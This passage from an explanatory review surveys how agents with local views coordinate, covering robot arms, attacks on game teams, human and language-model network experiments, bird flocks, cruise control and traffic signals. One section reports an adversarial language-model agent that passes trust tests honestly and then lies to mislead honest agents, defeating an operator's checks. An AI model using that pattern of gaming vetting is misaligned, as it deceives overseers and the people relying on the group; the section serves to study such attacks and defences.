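In the experiments so far, an agent that misjudges its neighbours usually reduces the team's performance slightly, but two robot arms lifting one object have to match each other throughout. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) trained two such arms to raise an industrial component without tilting it. An episode ended early if the distance between the grippers changed too much, because on real hardware that would squeeze or tear the part.

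In one version, a single controller read the joint angles of both arms and moved both. In the other, each arm chose its movements from its own six joint angles. During training, each arm's critic also received the other arm's joint angles but had to estimate the other arm's movements.

Eight of ten training runs succeeded in each version. The separate arms learned more slowly, especially at the start, when they often broke the safety limit. In the end they lifted the component above 1.4 metres, as the single controller did. Both versions also worked on real arms, in a lift that took about 24 seconds.

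This result is encouraging for local observation, but ten runs per version are too few to rule out a large difference. Eight successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

The task also makes it easy for each arm to do without its partner's position, because the final test began from the same pose every time, with no random disturbance. An arm's own joint angles then indicate how far the lift has progressed, and therefore roughly where the other arm should be. The arms can follow a shared plan, much as vehicles follow a timetable. If something knocked one arm off course, the other arm's joint angles would not reflect this unless the load transmitted the movement.

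The estimate of the partner's action has a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues train the estimator to output the action that the critic rates highest, rather than the action the other arm actually took. They in effect assume that the partner does what is best for the team, which is reasonable for two well-trained arms but wrong for a partner that is faulty or hostile.

### When one part of a robot fails

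Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when a partner fails. Their robot, an arm on a wheeled base, had to bring the tip of the arm to a given point. They compared three designs: one controller that observes and moves everything, two controllers that each observe everything, and two that each observe only local information.

With both the base and the arm working, all three designs reached the target points. The single controller came closest, and the two local controllers came nearly as close. Zhao and colleagues then switched off the arm, so that only the base could move the arm's tip to the target. The local controllers now came closest, while the two controllers with global information moved away from the target in all three trials. When the arm also started in an unfamiliar position, only the local design succeeded consistently. Simulations with ten repeats for each target showed the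 same pattern.

A likely reason is that the base's controller takes no readings from the arm, so an arm stuck in a position that never occurred in training can't give it unfamiliar inputs. The result probably doesn't extend to every fault, because in other tasks a working part would need to detect that its partner has failed to take over for it.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain this robustness, but its proof has a gap. The theorem compares two starting points that differ only at agents more than κ hops from some chosen agent, and it concludes that the whole team's value can hardly differ. The result of Qu and colleagues does establish that the chosen agent's value can hardly differ, but the proof then applies the same bound to every agent, including those right next to where the starting points differ. In a network of two unconnected halves, the theorem would imply that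 a fault in one half would not reduce the team's value.

### Attacks on a team

Simulated attacks measure how much worse a team performs when an opponent interferes with some of its members. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used six battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, in which each unit acts on what it can observe locally. The attacks briefly replaced some units' chosen actions with worse ones. The most severe kind disrupted one unit and then the teammates that responded to help it.

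| Interference | Win rate after ordinary training | Win rate after training against coordinated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Random | 78.6% | 95.9% |
| One targeted unit at a time | 69.6% | 93.6% |
| One unit, then those that respond | 39.4% | 93.4% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between scenarios. Under the coordinated attack, the ordinary team still won 84% of its battles in one scenario with three units a side, but its win rate fell from 98% to 11% in a scenario with eight units a side.

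Some of the extra damage comes from disrupting several units instead of one, so a fairer comparison is with an attack that hits the same number of units but picks those closest to the first victim. Lee and colleagues made this comparison in two scenarios and found that disrupting the units that responded did more damage. So the units that mattered most to the team weren't always the nearest ones, and a defence that protects only the units nearest a victim could miss them.

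Training against the attack restored most of the lost wins without reducing performance in normal play. Unaffected units learned to cover for the disrupted ones. The defence also worked against the other two kinds of interference, but all the tests took place in the same game.

These experiments measure damage by the number of battles lost. They don't record how a unit's losses depend on its distance from the attack, so they can't test the bound from the row-sum condition, under which an attacker's influence shrinks with every hop.

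### Finding the agents that could do most damage

In a large group, the harm depends on which agents fail. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the set of agents whose failure would reduce the team's reward the most, so that operators know how much damage failures could do. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 of 1,000 agents, and the paper proves that finding the worst set is NP-hard. Its approximate method found more damaging sets than earlier methods in 17 of 18 tasks, which included trained teams and a system with fixed rules.

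If agents were interchangeable, as mean-field models assume, every set of agents of the same size would be equally damaging. Li and colleagues argue that in practice agents start in different places, have different local states and interact with different neighbours. This agrees with the theory of network games, in which a player that bridges two groups can matter more than one with many links.

Distance from failed or hostile agents may offer little protection in these groups. Each agent in the model responds to its own state and to the average state of the whole group, which includes those agents, so they can influence everyone at once without a chain of neighbours. The other agents keep their original policies during the attack, so the results describe a team that doesn't notice or adapt.

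### Where the simulated tasks fall short

Most of these tasks favour local observation. Agents collide when they are close together, fires spread to the house next door, and a packet collides only with packets sent to the same access point. A single mistake also usually loses the team a small part of the reward. None of the tasks resembles the street with the reversible lane, where the whole team needs to know one distant fact. The game with randomly placed food comes closest, and agents with only their own view did very badly on its larger maps.

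Nayak and colleagues come closest to varying only the radius, in a single series of runs. In the other comparisons, the size of the input, the number of agents or the size of the map changed as well. A better control would keep the neural network and input length fixed and replace distant readings with readings from an unrelated episode. This would remove the information without changing the size of the learning problem.

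None of these experiments measures the optimality gap either, as the simulations of DeWeese and Qu did in several small tasks.

The least explored case is one where agents have a limited view and are also under attack. Lee and colleagues varied the attack but not how far units could see, while Nayak and colleagues varied the view but had no attackers. A wider view might help agents notice that a teammate has turned hostile, or it might let the hostile agent mislead more teammates. The robot with the disabled arm suggests the second, but it has only two parts, and its arm was broken rather than hostile.

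## Experiments on networks of people and of language models

Experiments on people and language models show whether agents that see only their neighbours can coordinate without first practising the task. People and language models bring their own habits and reasoning to a task, whereas trained agents practise one task until their policies fit it.

In most of these experiments, researchers put one participant at each node of a network, show each participant only what its neighbours choose or send, and score the whole group on a joint task, such as agreeing on a colour. They can then vary the network, what participants see or the incentives while keeping the task the same. People usually see their neighbours' current choices on a screen and can change their own at any time. Language models usually exchange written messages in rounds, as in the LOCAL model, and give their answers at the end.

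A group can fail because an agent never receives the information it needs, or because the agent has the information and uses it badly. Letting agents see more of the network or exchange more rounds of messages can fix the first problem but not the second.

### Colouring a network by hand

In January 2006, for *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort seated groups of 38 students at separate screens. Each student controlled one node and had to pick a colour that none of its neighbours had. The group had five minutes and only as many colours as the network needed. The reward for success was $5.

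The students solved 31 of 38 trials, and half of those took 44 seconds or less. The average times below count an unsolved trial as 300 seconds. In the two networks with hubs, a few nodes have far more links than the rest.

| Network | Colours | Average distance between nodes | Trials solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.8 hops | 5 of 6 | 144 s |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 hops | 7 of 7 | 121 s |
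| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 hops | 6 of 6 | 66 s |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 2.3 hops | 7 of 7 | 41 s |
| Hubs, fewer links | 3 | 2.6 hops | 2 of 6 | 220 s |
| Hubs, more links | 4 | 2.1 hops | 4 of 6 | 155 s |

In theory, a rule can two-colour a ring in one go only if each agent sees about a quarter of the way round. These students saw only their immediate neighbours, but they could keep changing colours for five minutes, and their neighbours could learn from each change, much as they would from a round of messages. Extra links shortened the path a clash had to travel before it disappeared, so the students finished faster.

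Some groups saw only their neighbours' colours, some also saw how many links each neighbour had, and some saw the colours of the whole network. A wider view helped on the rings, where students with a local view often swung back and forth between the two possible colourings, while those who saw the whole network settled on one almost directly. But it hurt on the networks with hubs, where all four groups that saw the whole network failed, whereas six of the eight with a local view succeeded.

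The students who saw everything could have ignored what they didn't need, so they must have used the extra information badly. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the busy display overwhelmed them, or that they watched distant nodes instead of their own neighbours. Four trials are very few, though. The networks with hubs also needed more colours than the rings, so it's unclear whether the hubs or the extra colours made the global view a hindrance.

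A network that is easy for people may be hard for other agents. Kearns and colleagues also ran a simple program that repeatedly picks a node with the same colour as a neighbour and gives it a colour none of its neighbours has, or a random colour if there is none. The program needed 378 colour changes on the plain ring and 8,797 on the ring with two leaders, which the students had solved fastest.

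At least 181 times, a student with no clash also deliberately created one, which the program never did. This was often an attempt to get the group out of a position where it seemed stuck, and it can be sensible. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* shows that short-sighted artificial agents can colour difficult networks without human help if they act at random often enough to find a solution but not so often that they never settle.

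### Agreeing and differing

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) gave people colouring and consensus tasks on the same family of networks. More long-distance links made consensus easier and colouring harder.

Two-colouring a ring is really a consensus task, which explains the apparent contradiction with the results on rings, where extra links made colouring faster. If we swap the names of the two colours at every second node, "differ from your neighbours" becomes "match your neighbours", and the two valid colourings become all red and all blue. The extra links in the 2006 experiment kept the network two-colourable, so the same renaming works there. The group had to choose between two global patterns, which is easier when distances in the network are shorter.

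With more colours, a node may have several acceptable choices, and distant nodes often don't need to agree on anything. A long link then adds another neighbour whose colour the node must avoid, without giving it any information it needs. This is probably why long links hindered colouring, and it fits the theory, in which consensus needs information from across the network but colouring with a spare colour does not.

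### How a minority wins a vote

Consensus gets harder when people want different outcomes. In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues paid 36 students only if all of them chose the same colour within one minute, but paid some more for red and others more for blue. Each student saw the current choices of their immediate neighbours. The group agreed in 55 of 81 trials, after an average of 44 seconds.

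In 27 of the trials, the researchers gave the best-connected 6, 9 or 14 students one preference and everyone else the other. The group agreed in 24 of these trials, always on the well-connected minority's colour. Most students first chose the majority's colour, then switched. They switched because many people can see a well-connected student's choice, so a colour that few people want can look popular to almost everyone.

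These trials count as successes, but the students earned less in total than they would have if the majority's colour had won. With mild preferences, each student earned $1.25 if the group agreed on the colour they favoured and $0.75 if it agreed on the other. If a minority of six wins, the group collects $30, compared with $42 if the other thirty win. With strong preferences, which paid $1.50 and $0.50, it collects $24 instead of $48. The students still did much better than if they had disagreed, which paid nothing. But a planner who knew everyone's preferences would have chosen the majority's colour, and the students were led to the minority's because they saw only their neighbours.

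In the other 54 trials, the students formed two equal camps. They agreed in 14 of 18 trials when most links ran between the camps, but in only 17 of 36 when links ran mostly within camps or were evenly balanced. Seeing opponents apparently prompted people to try the other colour early. Across all 81 trials, groups agreed in 22 of the 27 trials in which one side cared strongly and the other mildly, but in only 14 of the 27 in which both cared strongly. The side that cared more won 18 of those 22 agreements.

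A few well-placed links may not be enough to bring two factions to agreement. *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* varied the distance between the factions' leaders from one hop to four in groups of 16 people, and shorter distances didn't help the groups reach consensus. People may do better if they can choose their own links. In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, players who could do so avoided linking to those who already agreed with them, which kept the network from splitting into factions.

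### Five tasks for language models

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gave networks of language models five tasks: colouring the agents so that neighbours differ, with one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent had; pairing up neighbours; choosing coordinators so that every link had a coordinator on at least one end; electing a leader; and reaching consensus. All the agents in a network were copies of the same model, and each knew its own name, its neighbours' names, the number of agents and the number of rounds. A run counted as solved only if all the answers fitted together.

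The table shows the share of runs that seven of the ten models solved, on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

| Model | Colouring | Pairing | Coordinators | Leader | Consensus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 73% | 89% | 99% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 40% | 96% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 55% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 27% | 92% | 92% | 53% |
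| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 36% | 16% | 69% | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 12% | 22% | 86% | 99% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 18% | 8% | 19% | 69% | 26% |

This order is the reverse of what the theory of local algorithms would suggest, since electing a leader and reaching consensus require information from farthest away. Distance was no obstacle on those two tasks because the agents had enough rounds for information to cross the whole network.

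The consensus task was also easier than the one in the theory, because the agents had no starting values and any common answer counted as correct. Agents that always answer 0 would score 100% without sending a message, so the high scores don't show that the agents passed information to each other.

Copies of one model may well make the same choice by default, which helps them reach consensus but hinders colouring, where neighbours must choose different colours. Every network in these experiments allowed at least three colours, so agents choosing at random would have differed across at least two-thirds of the links on average. Agents using GPT-4.1 mini differed across only 58%.

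In theory, agents break such ties with random numbers. An agent running on o4-mini tried this by announcing a priority of 42 and asking its neighbours for theirs. They followed the plan without further explanation, but two of them picked the same number, 17. A program with a proper random number generator would rarely have this problem.

The smallest networks give the clearest evidence that reasoning was at fault. In a connected network of four agents, no agent is more than three hops from any other. The agents had four rounds for colouring, pairing and choosing coordinators, and enough rounds for information to cross the network in the other two tasks, so every agent could have learned the whole network. Yet no model did consistently well on all five tasks at that size.

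One of these four-agent runs failed after two agents believed a false claim about the network. All four agents were linked to one another, and three of them had agreed that three agents should serve as coordinators. In the last round, the remaining agent, Jeremy, announced that the network was a star with himself at the centre, so he alone should serve. Two of the others believed him, although they had been exchanging messages directly over links that a star doesn't have. The fourth noticed the contradiction and kept to the old plan, under which she wasn't a coordinator. This left Jeremy as the only coordinator, so the links among the other three agents had none.

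Outdated information also caused problems. In a pairing task with eight agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the agents, Kyle and Dorothy, told each other in the second round that they had other partners in mind. Both plans fell through. They could still message each other, but neither did, and both finally reported that no partner was free.

Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on larger networks, and its success rate fell to nearly zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. The scoring exaggerates this decline because a run succeeds only if every agent gives a suitable answer. If each of 100 agents does so 97% of the time, independently of the others, all of them do so in only 5% of runs.

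### Local tasks, global tasks and step-by-step help

In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do much better on tasks that nearby information can solve, as they should if distance were the main difficulty. They used 15 networks of 16 agents and made a harder version of each of three AgentsNet tasks that requires coordination across the network. For example, the agents had to colour the network with only three colours, or form as many pairs as possible instead of stopping when nobody could add another.

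They also varied how much help the agents received from a standard method in which agents with higher priority choose first and their neighbours adapt. Some agents got a description of the method's helper functions, the small steps it uses. Others got pseudocode (a program written for human readers) for those steps, the main routine or the whole method.

The table gives the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A perfect result scores 0, one mistake 0.69, two mistakes 1.61 and three mistakes 2.30.

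| Help | Colouring, spare colour | Colouring, three colours | Pairing until nobody can add a pair | As many pairs as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Steps described | 0.55 | 1.92 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Steps in pseudocode | 0.34 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Main routine in pseudocode | 1.05 | 2.49 | 1.85 | 1.37 |
| Everything in pseudocode | 0.76 | 1.89 | 2.61 | 1.85 |

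Without help, the agents did about as badly on the local colouring task as on the global one; the difference of 0.36 is smaller than its standard error. The agents had more than twice as many rounds as it takes a message to cross the network, so each could have learned everything in either version.

Help with the individual steps greatly improved the agents' results on local colouring, even though it gave them no new information about the network. An ordinary program that ran the same method solved every local task. These results are strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash had enough information but lacked a workable joint procedure.

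The extra detail in the full pseudocode made pairing much worse, perhaps because the model couldn't keep track of a long procedure. Even the best kinds of help improved pairing by too little to rule out chance. Of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B improved with every form of help, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed with any.

Rachmut and colleagues also tried a method that searches through all possible solutions and backs up at dead ends. Giving the models its full pseudocode cut the error on finding the smallest set of coordinators from 2.90 to 1.54, but no form of help from this method clearly improved three-colouring. Some of the language models beat the program that ran the search, because the program ran out of rounds. The limit on communication mattered only for this method, which needs a great many messages.

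### Data in pieces

Agents can fail to combine information even when nothing limits whom they contact. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents and ran 1,620 experiments. Depending on the version, agents could message any other agent, broadcast to everyone or share files. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In harder tasks, agents pass results along a chain, such as when each agent needs the total of all the numbers before its own share. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data, any agent may need data from any other.

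DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate at 37%, compared with 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1's success rates by number of agents.

| Task | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect short results | 85% | 72% | 69% | 66% | 38% | 41% |
| Pass results along a chain | 62% | 55% | 28% | 30% | 17% | 14% |
| Rearrange all the data | 36% | 17% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

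Some of this decline comes from the amount of data, which grew with the number of agents, rather than from coordination. GPT-OSS-120B working alone with all the data solved 97% of the easiest tasks at the two-agent size, but only 20% at the hundred-agent size, where a team of 100 solved 10%. Dividing the work therefore halved the success rate, and the rest of the decline came from the amount of data. On the hardest tasks at the fifty-agent size, the single model solved 27% and the team solved none.

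The agents often found a sensible way to communicate. When they looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all messages to one agent, and when they computed running totals, they wrote mostly to their neighbours in the chain. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well but reason badly about the messages they receive.

Their logs support a more mixed verdict. Of about 300 runs that they classified, 112 had agents that answered before hearing from enough others. In one, an agent had contacted 28 of 100 agents and answered 208 when the correct answer was 114. That agent lacked information, but only because it stopped asking. In 86 runs, agents had all the data and still computed the wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. In 90 runs, the agents ended with different answers. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

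A wider view would not have prevented any of this, because every agent could already reach all the others. Judging when they have heard enough is a separate skill, and agents on a sparse network need it just as much.

### Results that newer models may have overtaken

The models in these tests are old as of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. On the small AgentsNet networks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80%, up from 48% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The evidence for the collapse at 100 agents comes only from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that result is one of the most likely to be out of date.

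Language models are also likely to make fewer arithmetic mistakes now and to have less trouble following written procedures. GPT-6, which helped to prove how fast agents can choose coordinators, should have little trouble with a standard method for choosing them. It is less certain that a hundred copies would all follow the method without a mistake. If their errors are independent, each copy must be right 99.3% of the time for the group to succeed in half its runs.

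Better reasoning can also solve some problems that look structural. Copies of one model can avoid identical choices by using their unique names to decide who goes first, and they can ask again before relying on an old message. But no model can use a fact that hasn't reached it, as happens at the far end of the street with the reversible lane.

### When watching others lowers the total

In the experiments so far, participants mostly gained when the group succeeded. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) studied agents that earn individual rewards. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, played six games of 20 rounds each. They couldn't send messages, but after every round they all received an anonymous summary, such as the group's total contribution. The researchers also added links that each let one agent see another's past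 actions, and varied the number of links from zero to all 90 possible.

The table shows the group's total reward, with later rounds discounted. In the guessing game the score is minus the distance from the target, so it is always zero or below.

| Game | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Try an option of unknown value | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guess numbers that add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
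| Join a hunt that needs all ten | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Pay into a shared fund | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Pay into a fund that must reach a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Go to a bar that may be crowded | 192 | 125 |

More observation tended to help when one agent's good choice was also good for others to copy. An agent that discovers a valuable option, for example, saves the rest the cost of trying it. (In the hunt, the amount of observation had no clear effect.)

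In the shared fund, each token returns 0.5 to the agent that contributes it and 5 to the group, so every agent is tempted to let the others contribute. Judging by the totals, agents without links contributed an average of about 13 of their 20 tokens, and agents that saw everyone contributed about 6. The links helped the temptation spread, because agents that could watch the others copied low contributions.

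In the bar game, an agent that goes earns 10 if fewer than seven agents go and loses 2 otherwise, while an agent that stays home always earns 1. Sending exactly six agents every time would earn about 820, and ten agents that each tossed a fair coin would average about 510. The language models earned 192 without links and even less with all the links, roughly what they would have earned by staying home every night. Most of the shortfall therefore came from how this model plays rather than from what it saw.

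The arrangement of links also affected earnings. With 40 links, the worst arrangement in the last three games was two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge, which earned 13–33% less than the best. Ilami and Heydari think that harmful habits took hold inside each group and that too little information came from outside to correct them.

These results all come from one small model, as the researchers acknowledge. A stronger model might copy less, or might copy generous behaviour. The general point is safer, because economists have long known that extra information can leave every player in a game worse off. An operator who lets agents see everything may spread whatever they are already doing, good or bad.

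### One stubborn agent among language models

In the last three games, the best arrangement gave a few agents many more links than the rest. Those positions are also valuable to an attacker. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and told one agent to defend a wrong answer throughout. They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, and counted how often honest agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

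In groups of six, the attacker misled 65% of the honest agents when it was at the centre of a star, where the others could hear only from it. It misled 33% when all agents could talk to one another, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star, where its messages had to pass through an honest agent at the centre. This order held across the models, although some were much easier to mislead than others.

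If agents only averaged their neighbours' opinions, one stubborn agent would eventually win over everybody from any position. Most of the honest agents resisted an attacker at the edge of the network, which suggests that they kept some weight on their own first answer. A formula with such a weight accounted for 85–98% of the variation in the agents' reported beliefs. When the researchers fitted it to the first rounds only, it also predicted the last three rounds fairly well.

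No honest agent was more than two hops from the attacker, so the experiment can't show whether influence fades over longer distances. It also measures only the harm from listening to neighbours, because the score covers questions that the honest agents answered correctly when no attacker was present. An agent that ignored its neighbours could therefore never lose points, but ignoring them would hurt performance on a task that needs other agents' knowledge.

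The first defence, prompting honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive, generally reduced the damage, though it did little for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model. Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn agents also find it harder to agree when they should, which the attack score doesn't measure. Adding honest agents to enlarge the group from four to eight usually helped too, but least when the attacker was at the centre.

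The strongest defence used trust scores. An operator tested every agent on ten questions with known answers, attached each agent's score to its messages, and told the others to give high scorers the most weight. This worked well until the attacker answered the test questions honestly and began lying afterwards. The table shows the share of honest agents misled, averaged over the three positions.

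| Defence and attacker | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Initial test, attacker always lies | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Initial test, attacker lies later | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Initial test and later checks, attacker lies later | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead when there was no defence, but it became the easiest once the attacker had earned a high score. Its agents had been sceptical of a stubborn neighbour, and the operator's instructions overrode that scepticism.

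Random checks on a fifth of the later questions repaired most of the damage, but three of the five models remained easier to mislead than they had been with no defence. The checks also need someone who knows some of the right answers and oversees every agent. A network whose members see only their neighbours has no such overseer, and an agent at the edge of a star can't compare the centre's messages with anyone else's.

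## Observations of flocks, traffic and internet routing

In starling flocks, lines of cars and the internet, each unit acts mainly on what is next to it. Unlike in the experiments so far, nobody sets the task, the network or the scoring. Measurements of these systems show how far disturbances travel, but it is much harder to tell whether the units would have done better with more information.

### Seven neighbours in a flock of thousands

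A starling in a large flock can see many other birds, but it seems to respond to only a few. In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007) used stereo photographs taken at dusk over Rome's main railway station to reconstruct the positions of up to 2,600 birds in each of ten flocking events. A starling rarely had its nearest neighbour directly ahead or behind. This pattern weakened with each more distant neighbour and vanished at about the sixth or seventh. Ballerini and colleagues conclude that a starling interacts with six or seven others on average.

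The number of neighbours each starling responded to hardly changed with the density of the flock. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.68 metres in the densest flock and 1.51 metres in the sparsest, so the densest held about ten times as many birds in the same space. If starlings responded to every bird within a fixed distance, the number of neighbours would have varied about as much. Instead, they responded to birds farther away when the flock was sparser.

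Responding to a fixed number of neighbours may help to keep a flock together. In a simulated attack by a predator, flocks whose members did this most often stayed whole, while flocks whose members responded to everyone within a fixed distance most often broke into five pieces.

The evidence that each bird responds to six or seven neighbours is indirect, because it comes from the birds' positions and not from watching one bird react to another. A weak response to more distant birds might not be detectable from positions.

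### Correlations that grow with the flock

Several of the same researchers then measured how far apart two starlings can be and still move alike. In *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks* (2009), Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues studied 24 flocking events with 122 to 4,268 birds. They subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's own and compared the resulting deviations for birds at different distances from each other.

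Nearby birds deviated in the same direction. The correlation fell to zero at a distance of about 35% of the flock's length and was negative beyond that. The positive correlation therefore extended about 3 metres in the smallest flock (9 metres long) and about 30 metres in the largest (86 metres long). Deviations in speed gave almost the same percentage.

Part of this result is arithmetic, because deviations from an average add up to zero, so the correlation has to turn negative somewhere even if the birds ignore each other. Cavagna and colleagues therefore replaced the real deviations with artificial ones that were correlated only over short distances. The correlation then dropped to about zero and stayed there, unlike in the real flocks.

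The spread of influence through a flock has been compared to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a phrase to the next. The range depends on how much is lost at each step, not on how many players there are, as in a row of signals that each pass on a fixed share of a disturbance. The range can grow with the flock only if a disturbance hardly fades at each step.

Headings can behave like this because a starling aligns with its neighbours and nothing pulls it back to a particular compass direction. If a large part of the flock turns slightly, each bird in that part still matches its neighbours, so nothing reverses the turn. The formations of Bamieh and colleagues lose their shape for the same reason. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of such phenomena in living systems, accepts this explanation for direction but not for speed.

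Correlations in speed are harder to explain because flight favours a certain speed, and a pull towards it should damp any deviation. Cavagna and colleagues suspected that flocks sit near a critical point, with just enough noise for disturbances to spread as far as possible, but they called the strength of the correlation a mystery. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) again finds long-range correlations in speed and proposes that the pull is nearly absent for small deviations and strong for large ones. Small deviations could then spread through the flock, while the strong pull on large ones would keep birds from flying much too fast or too slowly.

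The range may stop growing once groups are large enough. *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (2013) points out that a long but limited range also appears to grow with group size when groups are small, and that the starling studies covered few flocks.

Measurements of starling flocks contradict the claim that an agent's actions are correlated mainly with those of nearby agents. In the largest flock, a bird's deviations from the flock's average motion were correlated with those of birds 20 metres away, far beyond the six or seven neighbours it responds to. This can happen without starlings watching the whole flock, because the movements of a bird's neighbours already reflect what birds further away are doing.

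The street with the reversible lane is the opposite case, because agents there need distant information even though there is no long-range correlation. The range of correlation is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent needs to see.

Long-range correlation probably helps starlings survive, because birds that haven't seen a falcon can turn away from it along with those that have. In a line of cars, however, the same ability to pass on disturbances is a problem.

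### Braking that grows from car to car

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed based on the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is changing. It has no information about cars further ahead. The chain calculation showed that a bound on influence can grow with distance under such conditions, but it did not show that any real disturbance grows this way.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested adaptive cruise control on the road. Seven identical cars followed a leader at 50 mph, each with its cruise control set to the shortest gap allowed. When the leader braked to 44 mph, each following car slowed more than the one ahead of it. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum for its cruise control, and its driver had to take over. The slowdown had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase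 of 23% per car.

Slowdowns grow as they pass from car to car partly because each car reacts late. By the time a car slows down, it has lost some of its gap. To recover the gap, it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, so it brakes harder, and the next car has to respond to a bigger slowdown. Gunter and colleagues estimated delays ranging from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

They also drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, one at a time, behind a lead car and fitted a mathematical model to each. By this calculation, all seven would amplify disturbances in a line of cars at both their shortest and longest gap settings, though at very different rates. In simulations, one model's cruise control began to cut out in lines of more than four cars, while another's still worked in a line of fifteen. For the car in the road test, the simulation predicted a slowdown of 21 mph, but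 the measured slowdown was 25 mph, so the calculations may understate the problem. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) had already reported the same fault in an electric luxury sedan.

Sensing only the car ahead can be enough to damp disturbances, so the seven systems in these tests could have done better with the measurements they had. Known designs damp disturbances using the same measurements, provided that the gap grows with speed and is long enough. In the simulations of the car from the road test, a longer gap setting also made the slowdown grow much more slowly. Cars that receive data from others in the line can damp disturbances at much shorter gaps, which would let more cars use the road safely.

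Gunter and colleagues didn't test human drivers, who also turn small slowdowns into jams, so the cars they tested may still do better than people. Newer models may behave differently.

### Nine junctions in Pittsburgh

Useful forecasts, like jams, can spread from one junction to the next. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a traffic-signal system of the same name at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. A computer at each junction plans its green lights for the traffic it expects over the next two minutes, and can revise the plan every second. It also sends its direct neighbours a forecast of the cars it is about to release, which they use in their own plans and forecasts.

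The team drove twelve busy routes through the area several times in March 2012, under the old signal plans, and again in June under the new system.

| Time of day | Cut in travel time | Cut in waiting time | Routes that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 8 of 12 |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 11 of 12 |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% | 8 of 12 |
| Evening | 18% | 28% | 8 of 12 |

Travel time, weighted by traffic, fell by 26%. Lighter traffic can't explain the improvement, because volumes were about 5% higher in June. But each time of day had only three or four sets of drives, and the people who measured the system had also built it.

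Most of the old signals ran preset plans during rush hours and responded to waiting cars without coordination at other times. The new system both adapted to traffic and exchanged forecasts, so the trial can't separate the benefits of the two. The trial is good evidence that signals that communicate only with their neighbours can improve on preset plans. But it didn't include a centralised adaptive system, so it doesn't show how much performance they lose without central control.

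The signals' information may not have been very local either, since each forecast reflects the forecasts that went into it. The junctions are 382 feet apart on average, so a car travelling at 25 mph without stopping would pass eleven of them in two minutes. In principle, information could cross the whole site within the planning period.

Smith and colleagues also had to add special rules for queues that block the junction behind them and for "nervousness", their term for neighbours that keep changing their plans in response to each other.

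### How the internet finds its routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that belong to telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. No central planner chooses the routes between them. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) instead:

1. A network that holds a block of addresses announces it to its neighbours.
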